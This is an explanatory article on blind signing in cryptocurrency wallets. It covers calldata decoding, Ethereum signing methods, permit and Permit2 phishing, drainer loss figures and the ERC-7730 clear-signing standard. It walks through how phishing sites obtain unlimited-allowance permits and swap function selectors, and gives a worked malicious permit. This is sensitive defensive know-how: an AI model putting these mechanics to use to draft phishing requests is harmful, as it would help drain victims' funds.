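# Blind signing and transaction simulation in cryptocurrency wallets

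## What a wallet asks its user to approve

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program or device that stores secret keys and uses them to authorise payments and other actions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Before using a key, the wallet shows its owner the proposed action to approve or reject. The action is encoded as data for machines, and many wallets cannot translate all of it into readable text. Blind signing means approving a transaction or message whose meaning the signer cannot read. Transaction simulation, one of the main remedies, predicts a transaction's effects before anyone signs it by running it on a copy of the blockchain's current state.

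Much of the work on the problem concerns Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. The *Trillion Dollar Security Project*, which the Ethereum Foundation (2025) launched to map the network's weaknesses, puts the capital on Ethereum at more than $600 billion. Its survey of users, developers and institutions found that people routinely approve transactions without understanding them, often because the wallet shows them raw hexadecimal data or a shortened address.

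### Keys, accounts and contracts

Whoever holds an Ethereum account's private key controls the account. The key is a secret random number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to f). Software derives a public key from it, and nobody can feasibly reverse that step. The software then computes a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint of fixed length, and the last 20 bytes of the hash are the account's address. The owner can use the private key to sign a piece of data. Anyone can then check that the key's holder signed that data, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. People hold keys rather than coins, as the Ethereum documentation page *Ethereum accounts* points out, and the funds stay on the ledger.

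A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It has its own address and balance but no private key, and it runs only when a transaction or another contract calls it. Its code cannot change after deployment, although developers often route calls through a fixed contract to a second one that they can replace. A change known as EIP-7702 also lets users attach contract code to their personal accounts. The Trillion Dollar survey lists this as a route to theft, since a malicious application can trick a user into delegating control of the whole account.

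Organisations seldom want one employee's key to control a treasury, so many use a multisig, an account (usually a contract) that executes a transaction only when a set number of its owners have signed, say three of five. A thief who steals one key can't move the funds with it alone. A multisig gives much less protection when every signer sees the same false description, as happened in the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

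### Tokens and allowances

Ethereum's own currency is ether. Other currencies on the network are tokens, which exist as balances in a contract's storage. One of them is USDT, which the company Tether issues and aims to keep worth one US dollar. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the standard functions of a token contract. A holder who calls `transfer` moves tokens at once. Calling `approve` only creates an allowance, which is permission for another address to move up to a set amount of the holder's tokens. That address can later call `transferFrom` repeatedly until it has used up the amount.

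Exchanges that run as smart contracts need allowances, because the contract has to collect one token before it pays out another. But many wallets propose an unlimited allowance with no expiry date, and the Trillion Dollar survey found that most offer no way to review existing allowances. If an attacker takes over an approved contract, even months or years later, they can drain the user's tokens without another signature.

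### The path of a request

Suppose a customer pays 100 USDT on a shop's website. Code on the site builds the transaction request. A transaction has a destination address, an amount of ether, a field for arbitrary data, limits on the fee, and a nonce (a counter that stops anyone from executing the same signed transaction twice). In this payment, the destination is the USDT contract and the amount of ether is zero. The shop's address and the 100 USDT appear only in the data field. This data, called calldata, tells a smart contract which function to run and with what values.

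An attacker can alter the request at its origin. The Trillion Dollar survey describes several ways, such as hijacking the site's domain name, injecting JavaScript into its pages or compromising its hosting. The page looks the same, but it produces a well-formed request with the attacker's address in place of the shop's.

The site then passes the request to the wallet through a JavaScript object in the web page, called the Provider. According to the *Ethereum Provider API* documentation for MetaMask, a widely used wallet, the site calls a function named `request` with the method name `eth_sendTransaction` and the transaction's fields. Any script on the page can read or overwrite the Provider, so *EIP-1193*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposals standard for this interface, advises developers to treat the object as if an adversary controlled it, keep private data out of it and validate everything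 that comes through it. Validation can catch a malformed request, but it cannot establish that the customer meant to pay this particular address.

The next steps are display and signature, and their security depends on the type of wallet. A software wallet runs on the same phone or computer as the browser, so malware that controls the machine may be able to falsify the display or steal the key. The owner usually keeps a backup called a seed phrase, a list of words from which software can regenerate the keys, and some people store it in plain text or on a cloud service. A hardware wallet is a separate device that stores the key and signs internally, so the computer sends it data and receives only a signature. Most hardware wallets also have a small screen intended as a trusted display, meaning that the party requesting approval cannot alter what it shows.

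The need for such a screen is older than cryptocurrency. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, considered a card attached to a computer that its owner could not trust. The card protected the key but had no trusted way to show the owner what it was about to sign. Their workaround used a separate verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad (a secret key used only once). A hardware wallet's screen is a much simpler solution, provided the owner can read what it shows and nobody tampered with the device before it was sold.

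Once a wallet has signed a transaction, nobody can change its bytes without invalidating the signature. The wallet broadcasts the transaction, and it waits in a pool of pending transactions until a validator, one of the computers that assemble and check blocks, includes it in a block. In the meantime, other transactions may change prices or a contract's storage, so the signed transaction can have a different result from the one the signer expected. This is much more likely with an exchange of one token for another than with a plain transfer.

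### Why the approval carries so much weight

Ethereum has no operator that can hold a suspicious transfer, as a bank can, or reverse a disputed purchase, as a card issuer can. The Trillion Dollar survey states that a recorded update leaves "no opportunity for intervention or reversal", and it attributes much of the burden on users to this. According to the documentation page *Transactions*, a block becomes "finalized" some time after its creation, after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it.

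Companies can sometimes stop a thief from using stolen funds. Tether can freeze the USDT at a given address, and an exchange can hold stolen funds that a thief deposits with it. Both work only if the company acts before the thief moves the money elsewhere, and neither helps with ether that stays in the thief's own account. For most losses, the owner can do nothing to stop the theft after approving the transaction.

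### One call, decoded by hand

The calldata for the payment looks like this, with spaces and line breaks added (the recipient is an address from an example in *Transactions*):

```
a9059cbb
00000000 00000000 00000000 4f6742ba db049791 cd9a37ea 913f2bac 38d01279
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 05f5e100
```

Two hexadecimal characters make one byte, so the first line holds 4 bytes and the others 32 each, 68 in all. The *Contract ABI Specification* for Solidity, the language developers use to write most Ethereum contracts, gives the rules for reading them. The first four bytes are the selector, which identifies the function. They are the first four bytes of the Keccak-256 hash of the function's name and parameter types, written here as `transfer(address,uint256)`. The values follow, each padded with zeros to 32 bytes. The second line is the recipient's 20-byte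 address, preceded by 12 bytes of zeros. The third is the number 0x5f5e100, or 100,000,000 in decimal.

That number is a count of the token's smallest units. USDT has six decimal places, so 100,000,000 units make 100 USDT. For a token with eighteen decimals, the same bytes would mean a ten-billionth of one token. The calldata does not include the number of decimals or the word "transfer". It identifies the function by a hash, which cannot be turned back into the text that produced it. The Solidity specification describes the encoding as "not self describing", so a reader needs a separate schema to decode it.

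The selector alone may not identify the schema, because four bytes allow only about 4.3 billion selectors and unrelated functions can share one. Several known functions have the selector a9059cbb, so *Transactions* identifies the one in its example by checking the contract's source code on Etherscan, a public site for inspecting the blockchain. The token's name and decimals come from functions that Vogelsteller and Buterin made optional. A counterfeit token can also return "USDT" as its symbol, because the contract's own code sets the symbol. A wallet that displays "Send 100 USDT" has therefore relied on several facts from outside the 68 bytes, including the identity of the contract at the destination address.

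Changing only the selector can turn a payment into an allowance. If 095ea7b3, the selector for `approve(address,uint256)`, replaces a9059cbb and the remaining 64 bytes stay the same, the recipient gets nothing now but may withdraw up to 100 USDT at any later time. The address and the amount, which a careful user would check, are identical in both requests. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. 78% checked the token amount and 71% the recipient's address, but respondents found function names the hardest part of a request to understand.

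### Blind signing and "what you see is what you sign"

"Blind signing" can be confused with the blind signature, a cryptographic technique from Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) in which one party disguises a message before another signs it. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (Bhardwaj, 2025) compares this to having a sealed envelope signed so that the signature is valid for the letter inside. A bank can certify a digital coin without being able to trace it later, and an election authority can certify a ballot without learning the vote. The concealment is meant to protect the privacy of the person who requested the signature. When a wallet user signs blind, the concealment doesn't benefit the user, who bears any loss that results.

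Other digital signature systems share this problem with wallets. Estonians have produced more than 600 million signatures with their state identity cards and related services. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* (Veromann, 2021) also uses the term "blind signing" for the card's browser signing process, in which a website sends the card software only the hash of a document and the citizen enters a PIN without any way to check which document the hash belongs to.

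The abbreviation in that title stands for "what you see is what you sign", a requirement that Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen formulated in the 1990s for legally binding electronic signatures. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, objected that the phrase is false if taken literally. Nobody sees the bits of a document; people see one of many possible renderings of them. They proposed a more exact condition:

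F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here F_S is the chain of transformations that turns the document's bits into what the signer sees, F_V is the corresponding chain for whoever verifies the signature later, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two renderings may look different, as a fax does from its original, but they must mean the same thing on any system and at any later time.

On a blockchain, a machine receives the bytes and executes them, so the wallet's description has to match what the transaction does rather than another display of the same data. This is harder because the effect also depends on the contract's code and the state of the ledger when the transaction runs. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), which announces a shared format for readable descriptions called ERC-7730, nevertheless adopts the old phrase as the Ethereum Foundation's goal.

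A user who approves a request needs to know what instruction the data contains, what that instruction will do, and whether the key will sign the same data the screen shows. Decoding the data reveals the instruction, which in the example is a call to `transfer` with an address and an amount.

A function's name does not reliably indicate the call's likely effect, because it is only a label that the developer chose. A hostile contract can have a function called `transfer` or `claimReward` that does something else, and a wallet that decodes the call correctly would still display the reassuring name. Qin and Duan observe that ordinary wallets can show a legible token symbol, address and amount while the consequence, such as an unlimited allowance, remains obscure.

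A correct decoding and an accurate prediction help the user only if they describe the same bytes that reach the key. Lioy and colleagues therefore require that the display and the signing device receive exactly the same string of bits. Veromann cites Dokobit, a signing service popular in Estonia, as a system without that guarantee. People can open a document in the browser before they sign, but they cannot be certain that it is the document they are signing. The system lacks binding, the property that makes an approval valid only for the exact action the approver was shown. A digital signature ties the signer to a string of bytes with great certainty, but the link between those bytes and what the screen shows depends on the software and hardware in between.

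## Reading a signature request: raw hashes, text messages and typed data

The 100 USDT payment to the shop was a transaction, which the wallet signs and broadcasts. A website can also ask the user to sign a message. The wallet then returns the signature to the site and broadcasts nothing, so the user pays no fee and no balance changes. Sites use signed messages for logins, offers to sell and allowances. Whoever receives the signature can keep it and use it later.

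Four methods account for most of the requests that Ethereum wallets have had to display:

| Method | What the key signs | What the signer can read | Where else the signature could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eth_sendTransaction` | a complete transaction | destination, ether, and the calldata if the wallet can decode it | nowhere, because the nonce allows one execution |
| `eth_sign` (MetaMask's version) | any 32-byte hash | hexadecimal digits | anything with that hash, including a transaction |
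| `personal_sign` | a fixed prefix and a message | the message, if it is text | any site or contract that accepts the same message |
| `eth_signTypedData_v4` | a hash of named fields and a "domain" | the fields' names and values | only where the domain matches, though perhaps more than once |

Qin and Duan rate the readability of typed data as medium, of transactions as partial and of the other two methods as low.

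### Why MetaMask withdrew eth_sign

An Ethereum key always signs a 32-byte hash, whatever the request looks like. With `eth_sign`, the website supplied the hash. MetaMask's *What is 'eth sign' and why is it a risk?* warns that the requesting site could apply the signature to "pretty much anything" and that the signer had no way to check what they were signing. A hostile site could build a transaction that sent the victim's ether to the attacker, hash it, and present the hash as part of a login. The victim would see 64 hexadecimal digits, and signing them would produce a valid signature for the transaction. The attacker could then attach the signature and broadcast the transaction.

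Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, trace the flaw to the way Ethereum prepared data for hashing. Software first converted a transaction to bytes in a format called RLP, but it hashed any other string of bytes as it stood:

encode(transaction) = RLP(transaction)
encode(bytes) = bytes

Each rule works by itself, but they fail together because a site can submit a message whose bytes are the RLP form of a transaction, and the signature on the message is then also valid for the transaction. The developers of Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum node, solved this by adding a prefix to every message. A participant in the discussion of *EIP-3361*, a proposal for a replacement method, pointed out that the official specification of `eth_sign` includes the prefix. MetaMask's version left it out and became the more common one because so many people used MetaMask.

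According to MetaMask's *Signing methods*, the wallet's early developers had not designed its interface for untrusted websites. They kept `eth_sign` because some companies' internal tools relied on it, and showed users "the most frightening possible message" before signing. In 2023 MetaMask turned the method off by default. Parikh (2024), in *Deprecation of eth_sign*, proposed removing it because scammers could still persuade people to turn it back on. MetaMask's current developer documentation lists only `personal_sign` and `eth_signTypedData_v4` as supported methods for signing data.

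### Text messages

`personal_sign` puts a fixed prefix before the message: the byte 0x19, the words "Ethereum Signed Message:", a line break and the message's length. *EIP 191*, one of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, explains that starting with 0x19 ensures the signed data can never be a valid transaction. In RLP, any byte up to 0x7f is a complete item by itself, so data that starts with 0x19 and continues is one item followed by something else.

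The prefix alone does not prevent signatures meant for one account from being reused on another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol own one multisig, Alice, Bob and Dan own another, and each needs two signatures. Alice and Bob sign an instruction for the first account. If the signed data does not identify the account, an attacker can submit both signatures to the second one, which will also accept them. *EIP 191* therefore defines a format that puts the address of the intended account before the instruction.

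A wallet can display a `personal_sign` message as ordinary text, which made the method popular for logins. A site sends a challenge, the user signs it, and the site checks the signature. But a phisher can begin a login at the real site, copy its challenge to a fake site and have a victim sign it there. The phisher then sends the signature to the real site and gets into the victim's account. Even a victim who reads the whole message cannot tell who will use the signature. MetaMask advises developers to put the site's domain or the current time in the challenge. The Sign-In with Ethereum standard does this more systematically by including a site name and a nonce in the login message. The Block's *MetaMask adds EIP-4361 so users can securely log into websites* (2023) reported that MetaMask had begun comparing the named domain with the site that made the request.

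A site doesn't have to send readable text, however. A `personal_sign` message can consist of binary data, and Qin and Duan warn that such a message can hide an authorisation behind a phrase such as "verify your account to continue". Developers also wanted contracts to act on signed messages, but the prefix makes these signatures expensive for a contract to check. Both problems led to typed data.

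### How typed data becomes a signature

Typed data is a message with named and typed fields, which a wallet signs under the EIP-712 standard. The site sends the wallet the field definitions, the values and a "domain" that describes the application or contract the signature is meant for. The wallet displays each value next to its field name and computes one hash from all of this data.

A permit is a good example. It is a signed message that grants an allowance without the holder sending a transaction. Lundfall (2020), in *ERC-2612*, defines its fields, and Ethernauta's *EIP-712* gives the domain values for USDC, a dollar token from the company Circle. With ‖ for joining bytes end to end, the calculation is:

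```
typeHash = keccak256("Permit(address owner,address spender,
                      uint256 value,uint256 nonce,uint256 deadline)")

structHash = keccak256(typeHash ‖ owner ‖ spender ‖ value ‖ nonce ‖ deadline)

domainTypeHash = keccak256("EIP712Domain(string name,string version,
                            uint256 chainId,address verifyingContract)")

domainSeparator = keccak256(domainTypeHash ‖ keccak256("USD Coin")
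                            ‖ keccak256("2") ‖ 1 ‖ USDC contract address)

digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ structHash)
```

(The quoted definitions contain no line breaks in practice.)

The wallet first writes out the type definition as a line of text and hashes it. It then converts each value to 32 bytes, padding numbers and addresses and hashing text and byte strings, which can have any length. It places these values after the type hash, in the order of the definition, and hashes the resulting 192 bytes to get the struct hash. If a field contains another set of fields, the wallet calculates a struct hash for the inner set and uses that as the value.

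The wallet computes the domain separator by applying the same procedure to the description of the domain. Finally, it joins the bytes 0x19 and 0x01, the domain separator and the struct hash (66 bytes in all) and hashes them to produce the digest that the key signs. The byte 0x19 again means the message cannot be a transaction, and 0x01 marks it as typed data.

The type hash covers field names as well as types. Bloemen and colleagues considered the function selectors used in calldata but rejected them, partly because four bytes are too few. Selectors also omit parameter names, so `transfer(address,uint256)` has the same selector whether the number is an amount of money or the serial number of a collectible.

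Including the names also makes some deceptions harder. If a phishing site changed `spender` to `recipient` so that the wallet displayed the wrong label, the type hash would change and the USDC contract would reject the signature. This doesn't protect users from a malicious contract, because its developer can choose any field names. The developer also chooses the domain's name and the name of the message type. MetaMask displays both prominently and tells developers to treat them as part of a "user-facing security interface".

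### The replays that a domain prevents

In a replay attack, someone submits a genuine signature a second time, or in a place the signer did not intend. The same key controls the same address on every Ethereum-compatible blockchain, so a permit signed for one network might also be valid on another. The `chainId` field prevents this, and Bloemen and colleagues recommend that a wallet refuse to sign if the field doesn't match the network in use. The `verifyingContract` field distinguishes contracts on the same network. Without it, an attacker could ask for a permit over a worthless token and submit the signature to a valuable one, since both tokens define the message in the same way. The `name` and `version` fields distinguish applications and their releases, and designers can add a value called a salt if they need a further distinction.

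All these fields are optional, and the protection depends on how the contract uses them. Lundfall describes a contract that calculates its domain separator once, at deployment, and stores it. If the blockchain later splits in two, both copies of the contract hold the same separator and accept the same permits.

EIP-712 does not prevent someone from submitting a signed message twice to its intended contract. Bloemen and colleagues leave that to each application, and permits use a nonce to prevent it. The domain's fields also don't identify the website that made the request. A phishing site can therefore request a USDC permit in which every domain field, including the name, network and contract address, is correct.

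### A permit that costs nothing today

Suppose a fake site offers free tokens and asks a visitor to "verify" a wallet. The request is a USDC permit with these values:

```
owner     the visitor's address
spender   an address the attacker controls
value     115792089237316195423570985008687907853269984665640564039457584007913129639935
nonce     0
deadline  1798761600
```

The `owner` is the account whose tokens the permit covers, and the `spender` is the address that may move them. The `value` is 2^256 − 1, the largest number the field can hold. This is far more than the number of USDC units in existence, so the allowance is unlimited in practice. The `nonce` must match a counter that the token contract keeps for each owner and raises by one after every permit. Here it is zero because the visitor has never used a permit. The `deadline`, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is midnight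 UTC on 1 January 2027. Lundfall notes that a deadline of 2^256 − 1 would make the permit effectively permanent.

When the visitor signs, nothing happens on the blockchain. The balance and allowances stay the same, so the visitor may conclude that the site was harmless. At any time before the deadline, the attacker can call the token contract's `permit` function with the signed values and the signature. The contract checks the deadline, the nonce and the signature, then records the allowance. The attacker then calls `transferFrom` and takes the whole balance, including any tokens that arrived after the visitor signed. The attacker pays the fees, and the visitor sees no further request.

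Lundfall designed the permit because, under the original token standard, a holder needs ether to pay for an `approve` transaction even when the tokens represent dollars. With a permit, a company or any other address can submit the approval for the holder. Lundfall acknowledges that this gives the submitter "a free option" to use or withhold the permit, and suggests a short deadline, but on a phishing site the attacker sets the deadline.

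A victim who realises the mistake in time has to cancel a permit that does not appear in any list of allowances. They can use up its nonce, for instance by submitting a new permit for zero tokens, so that the contract rejects the attacker's copy. Moving the tokens to another account also works.

### Other ways to sign away control

Many tokens have no `permit` function. Uniswap, an exchange that runs as smart contracts, built a shared contract called Permit2 that lets users approve transfers of these tokens by signature. A user gives Permit2 an ordinary allowance for a token, and applications can then collect that token through Permit2 with a signed message. This saves fees and repeated approvals, but someone who has used Permit2 with a token can lose that token through one free signature, even if the token's own contract does not support permits. MetaMask's *Signature phishing* points out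 that an attacker may wait weeks before using a Permit2 signature. By then the victim may have visited hundreds of sites and be unlikely to identify the one responsible.

NFTs (non-fungible tokens) each represent a single item, such as a digital artwork. Their contracts have a function called `setApprovalForAll`, which takes an address and a yes or no, but no amount or expiry date. A "yes" lets the address move every NFT the owner holds in that collection. It also covers NFTs the owner acquires later, according to Basis Desk's *NFT and Token Approval Phishing* (2026). Unlike a permit, the approval is a transaction with a fee and a public record. As with any allowance, no tokens move until the attacker makes a further call.

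An EIP-7702 authorisation goes further because it attaches contract code to the whole account. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) describes phishing sites that present one as a "wallet upgrade" or "eligibility confirmation". Such authorisations were also involved in the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, which *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) reports as the largest in the industry's history. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* found that a signed authorisation had given the attacker's code control of one of the exchange's wallets four minutes before the money left. The day after the theft, it was still unclear who had been able to sign with that wallet's key, so a misleading prompt may not have been involved.

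On the Solana blockchain, a victim can sign away an account without any special message format. Every account has an owner recorded on the ledger, and a person's tokens are kept in token accounts separate from their main account. *SolPhishHunter* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes phishing transactions that use an instruction called `SetAuthority` to make the phisher the owner of a token account. Another instruction, `Assign`, can give control of the victim's main account to a program that the phisher wrote. In one case the victim signed both, and the phisher moved the tokens in a later transaction.

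Li and colleagues found two other tricks. A Solana transaction can contain many instructions, and one phishing transaction they examined used this to empty a wallet of four tokens and Solana's own currency at once. Phishers also generate addresses that resemble those of Solana's built-in programs, such as ones ending in "11111", because most wallets display only the first and last few characters. A search for all three patterns found 8,058 phishing transactions and losses of nearly $1.1 million. About 94% of the detections were correct. Total losses to phishing on Solana are certainly higher. Li and colleagues cite an earlier count of more than $4.17 million taken through two phishing toolkits by January 2024.

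### What these signatures cost their victims

Criminals who steal through signatures mostly use wallet drainers, ready-made software for phishing sites that requests the signatures and then collects the assets. Scam Sniffer, a company that sells protection against them, publishes the most detailed annual count:

| Year | Losses | Victims | Thefts of $1 million or more | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
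| 2023 | $295 million | 324,000 | 13 | $24.05 million |
| 2024 | $494 million | 332,000 | 30 | $55.48 million |
| 2025 | $83.85 million | 106,106 | 11 | $6.5 million |

Scam Sniffer counts thefts through phishing websites on Ethereum and compatible networks, using the dollar value on the day of the theft. It leaves out losses from stolen keys, hacked exchanges and faulty contracts. It can count only thefts by the drainers it can track, and describes its totals as a lower bound.

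Losses fell by 83% in 2025. They still fell from about $323 million to $61 million when thefts of $1 million or more are excluded, so a few very large thefts do not explain the change. The decline began during 2024, when losses dropped from $187 million in the first quarter to $51 million in the last. Scam Sniffer connects phishing with market activity, and the worst quarter of 2025 coincided with a strong rise in the price of ether. It also suggests that criminals may have moved to stealing keys and deceiving selected victims directly, which its method would miss. The figures cannot show how much of the fall is due to better wallets.

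Permits cause the largest losses of these signatures. Permit and Permit2 messages accounted for 38% of the value of the largest thefts in 2025, including the $6.5 million case, and Scam Sniffer put their share at 56.7% in 2024. Most victims lose much less, and the average loss in 2025 was $790. Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* estimates that one drainer took over $9 million from more than 30,000 people in six months, or about $300 each.

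Mid-year figures from CertiK and Beosin don't show whether the fall in drainer thefts continued into 2026, because they cover different sets of losses. CertiK (2026), a security company, counted $366 million in phishing losses across 63 incidents in the first half of the year, 10.8% less money and 52.3% fewer incidents than a year earlier. Those percentages imply losses of about $411 million in the first half of 2025, whereas Scam Sniffer's monthly figures for that period add up to less than $40 million. CertiK evidently records far fewer cases but includes kinds of deception that Scam Sniffer leaves out. Four "social engineering" attacks, in which criminals manipulate a chosen victim, made up about 85% of its 2026 total. Beosin lists one such theft in the same months, of $282 million from a single holder of bitcoin, whose network has no token allowances or permits. Beosin's totals exclude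 minor phishing losses.

### Where typed data stops being readable

Typed data labels every field, but a label does not explain a value that is a hash. The NFT marketplace Blur lets sellers list many items by signing one message, called "Root", which contains a single hash that stands for all the listings. A wallet can display the hash but can't show which NFTs are for sale or at what price, because the listings are not in the message. MetaMask reports that fake copies of Blur have used such messages to take all the NFTs in a victim's account.

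A `bytes` field causes a different problem. The wallet receives the field's whole content, but EIP-712 does not define what the content means. Multisig owners often sign typed data that contains a destination, an amount of ether and a `data` field, which holds the call the account will make. That field is ordinary calldata, like that of the USDT payment, and the call may contain further calls. The wallet needs a separate schema for each layer. Without one, it labels the fields but shows the most important one as hexadecimal, as it did for the people who approved the Bybit transaction.

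## Describing a transaction in plain words: the ERC-7730 clear-signing standard

Without a schema, people have to approve data like the unbroken string of about 300 hexadecimal digits shown in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), an article by the security company Trail of Bits. The string's layout fits the five fields of a permit, with an unlimited value and a deadline in December 2022, but few people would notice that on a small screen. Trail of Bits argues that the signer is in effect trusting the computer to have sent a legitimate transaction to the hardware wallet.

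ERC-7730 is a shared format for files, called descriptors, that contain the information wallets need to display a particular contract's calls or messages. Descriptors make clear signing possible, which means showing the signer a readable description derived from the exact data to be signed. The standard's designers expect an application's developers to write the descriptor once, for use in every wallet that supports the format.

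### From 68 bytes to a sentence

The ERC-7730 specification on Ethereum's standards site starts with a token transfer. Adapted to USDT and without the punctuation of JSON, the file format it uses, the descriptor looks like this:

```
context
    chain 1, contract 0xdAC17F958D2ee523a2206206994597C13D831ec7
metadata
    owner: Tether     contract name: USDT
display
    transfer(address to,uint256 value)
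        intent:               Send
        interpolated intent:  Send {value} to {to}
        fields:
            value   label "Amount"   format tokenAmount, token address @.to
            to      label "To"       format addressName
```

The context is a set of conditions that the transaction must meet before the wallet may use the descriptor. The metadata holds fixed facts about the contract, such as its owner's name. The display part contains an entry for each function, with instructions for showing its values.

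When the customer pays the shop 100 USDT, the wallet first compares the transaction's network and destination with the descriptor's context. Chain 1 is Ethereum's main network and the address is that of the USDT contract, so the descriptor applies. The wallet then removes the parameter names from the display entry and hashes the result, `transfer(address,uint256)`. The first four bytes of the hash are a9059cbb, which matches the selector in the calldata. Other functions share this selector, but the wallet doesn't confuse them because it considers only the functions listed for this contract.

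The wallet can now decode the other 64 bytes as an address called `to` and a number called `value`, which is 100,000,000. Because `value` has the format `tokenAmount`, the wallet looks up the token's decimals and symbol, for which it needs the token's address. It gets that address from `@.to`, where `@` refers to the transaction itself, whose destination is the USDT contract. The plain `to` is the shop's address inside the calldata. USDT has six decimals, so the wallet shows the amount as "100 USDT".

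To apply `addressName`, the wallet looks up the recipient's name in a source it trusts, such as the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links names ending in ".eth" to addresses. If the shop has registered shop.eth, the wallet fills the gaps in the interpolated intent and displays "Send 100 USDT to shop.eth".

A descriptor can also expose a swapped selector. If an attacker turns the payment into an allowance, the wallet finds the entry for `approve`, displays "Approve" instead of "Send" and labels the address "Spender". Above a threshold set in the descriptor, it replaces the amount with "Unlimited". The specification's general example for tokens sets the threshold at half the largest number the field can hold, and a descriptor for a particular token can lower it. An allowance just under the threshold appears as a very long number, even though it is unlimited in practice.

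Descriptors also work for EIP-712 typed data. The context then lists values that the message's domain must contain, and the hash of the message's type definition must match the one in the descriptor. One of the specification's sample sentences is "Approve {spender} to spend up to {amount} on your behalf until {deadline}". With this template, a wallet could show the 78-digit number in the free-token phishing permit as "Unlimited USDC" and 1798761600 as 1 January 2027. The description would be accurate, because the phisher requested a genuine USDC permit, but the visitor would still have to realise that a free-token offer doesn't need one.

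### When a lookup fails

The sentence relies on information from outside the calldata, some of which may be unavailable, so Ethereum's specification defines fallbacks. If the wallet cannot find the token's decimals and symbol, it should show the raw number, 100000000, with the warning "Unknown token". Without that warning, a reader could mistake the payment for a hundred million dollars. If the recipient has no trusted name, the wallet shows the address, which it may shorten on a small screen.

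If the wallet cannot fill a gap in a sentence, it must discard the sentence. It then shows the fixed intent, "Send", and lists the fields separately. A function the descriptor does not cover should appear as "Unknown function" with its raw arguments. Some newer tokens encrypt amounts, and a wallet that cannot decrypt one may display "Send [Encrypted Amount] to shop.eth".

A wrong lookup is more dangerous than a missing one because it produces no warning. Even the specification's example for DAI, another dollar token, mistakenly assumes six decimals, although DAI's contract uses eighteen. A wallet with that error would show one DAI as one trillion DAI.

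### Calls inside calls, and several calls at once

Descriptors can also handle the nested calls that multisig owners sign. The outer descriptor assigns the format `calldata` to the argument that holds the inner call and specifies where to find the address that will receive that call. The wallet then searches for a second descriptor that matches this address and the inner call's selector. The outer descriptor can also pass on the amount of ether and the address of the account that will make the inner call, since the inner description may depend on them.

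Each account design needs its own descriptor because each has its own version of the outer function, often called `execute`. Every contract that the account calls needs a descriptor too. If the wallet has no descriptor for the inner call, or can't process nested calls, the specification lets it display only a hash of the call, with the target's name if it knows one. A hash is useful only to someone who can compare it with one calculated independently, as ERC-8213 proposes. ERC-7730 expects hardware wallets to support nesting only with restrictions at first.

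Applications can also ask for several calls in one request, under EIP-5792. The wallet can show each call on its own screen or join the descriptions with "and". In one example from Ethereum's specification, the joined sentence describes giving Uniswap an allowance of 1,000 USDC and swapping that sum for at least 0.25 WETH (ether in the form of a token). This is much easier to follow than two blocks of data, but a batch of ten calls makes a very long sentence. Wallets may shorten it if the user can expand it again.

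A one-sentence description can leave out important details. The specification's suggested sentence for a permit that covers several tokens is "Approve {spender} to spend multiple tokens until {sigDeadline}", which leaves out the tokens and the amounts. Those appear only in the separate fields. A wallet must display the sentence or the fields, but not necessarily both, although the security guidelines recommend at least making the fields easy to access.

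A descriptor's author also decides which fields the user sees. Setting a field's visibility to `never` removes it from the screen. A safer setting, `mustMatch`, also hides the field but makes the wallet raise an error unless the value is on a list of expected values. It suits technical parameters that are the same in every honest transaction.

### Who vouches for the description

A descriptor reaches the wallet separately from the transaction. Bruikman points out that this lets descriptors cover existing applications. However, the blockchain never checks the description, so a transaction executes the same way even if its description is false. Someone else has to make sure the description is accurate.

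A contract's developers know best what it does, but a dishonest developer also has the strongest motive to misdescribe it. A descriptor's context only identifies the contract it belongs to. A thief can give a malicious contract a false descriptor as easily as a false function name, and a reviewer has to read the contract's code to catch the false description.

According to Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, developers submit a descriptor to the Clear Signing Registry as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared collection of files. Compatible wallets then fetch the data automatically. Developers therefore don't have to negotiate with each wallet company separately, but a harmful entry accepted into the registry could reach users of many wallets at once.

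The Ethereum Foundation's design relies on attestations, covered by the companion proposal ERC-8176, in which independent reviewers vouch for a descriptor's accuracy. Anyone can contribute a descriptor, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. Two wallets that support ERC-7730 but accept different reviewers could therefore show the same request differently, one as a sentence and the other as raw data. Most users probably don't know whose judgement their wallet relies on.

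An attestation can also become outdated when developers replace the code behind a proxy, the fixed address that users call. The specification recommends binding the descriptor to that address and updating the descriptor when an upgrade changes the available functions. But an upgrade can change what a function does without changing its name or parameters. The old descriptor would still match, so the wallet would display an outdated description of the function.

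Ledger has released tools that may reduce the work of writing and reviewing descriptors. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) lists a linter, which checks a descriptor against common-sense rules, and a tester, which tries it on real wallet software with sample transactions. It also lists two tools that use language models, one to draft a descriptor from a contract's source code and the other to audit a finished descriptor. These can help with the many existing contracts. They are less reassuring as a replacement for human review, especially if a developer uses similar models for both tasks, since the audit might repeat the draft's mistakes.

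### The abuses that the standard anticipates

The security part of Ethereum's specification describes several ways to make a harmful request look harmless, and recommends a defence against each:

| Abuse | How it works | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned registry | An attacker submits a valid but misleading descriptor | Proof of who wrote it and who controls the contract, a public history of changes, approval by several parties, and monitoring |
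| False token name | A worthless token returns "USDT" as its symbol | Lists of known tokens, and a warning for all others |
| False address name | A compromised name service links a trusted name to the wrong address | The full address next to the name, with the name's source |
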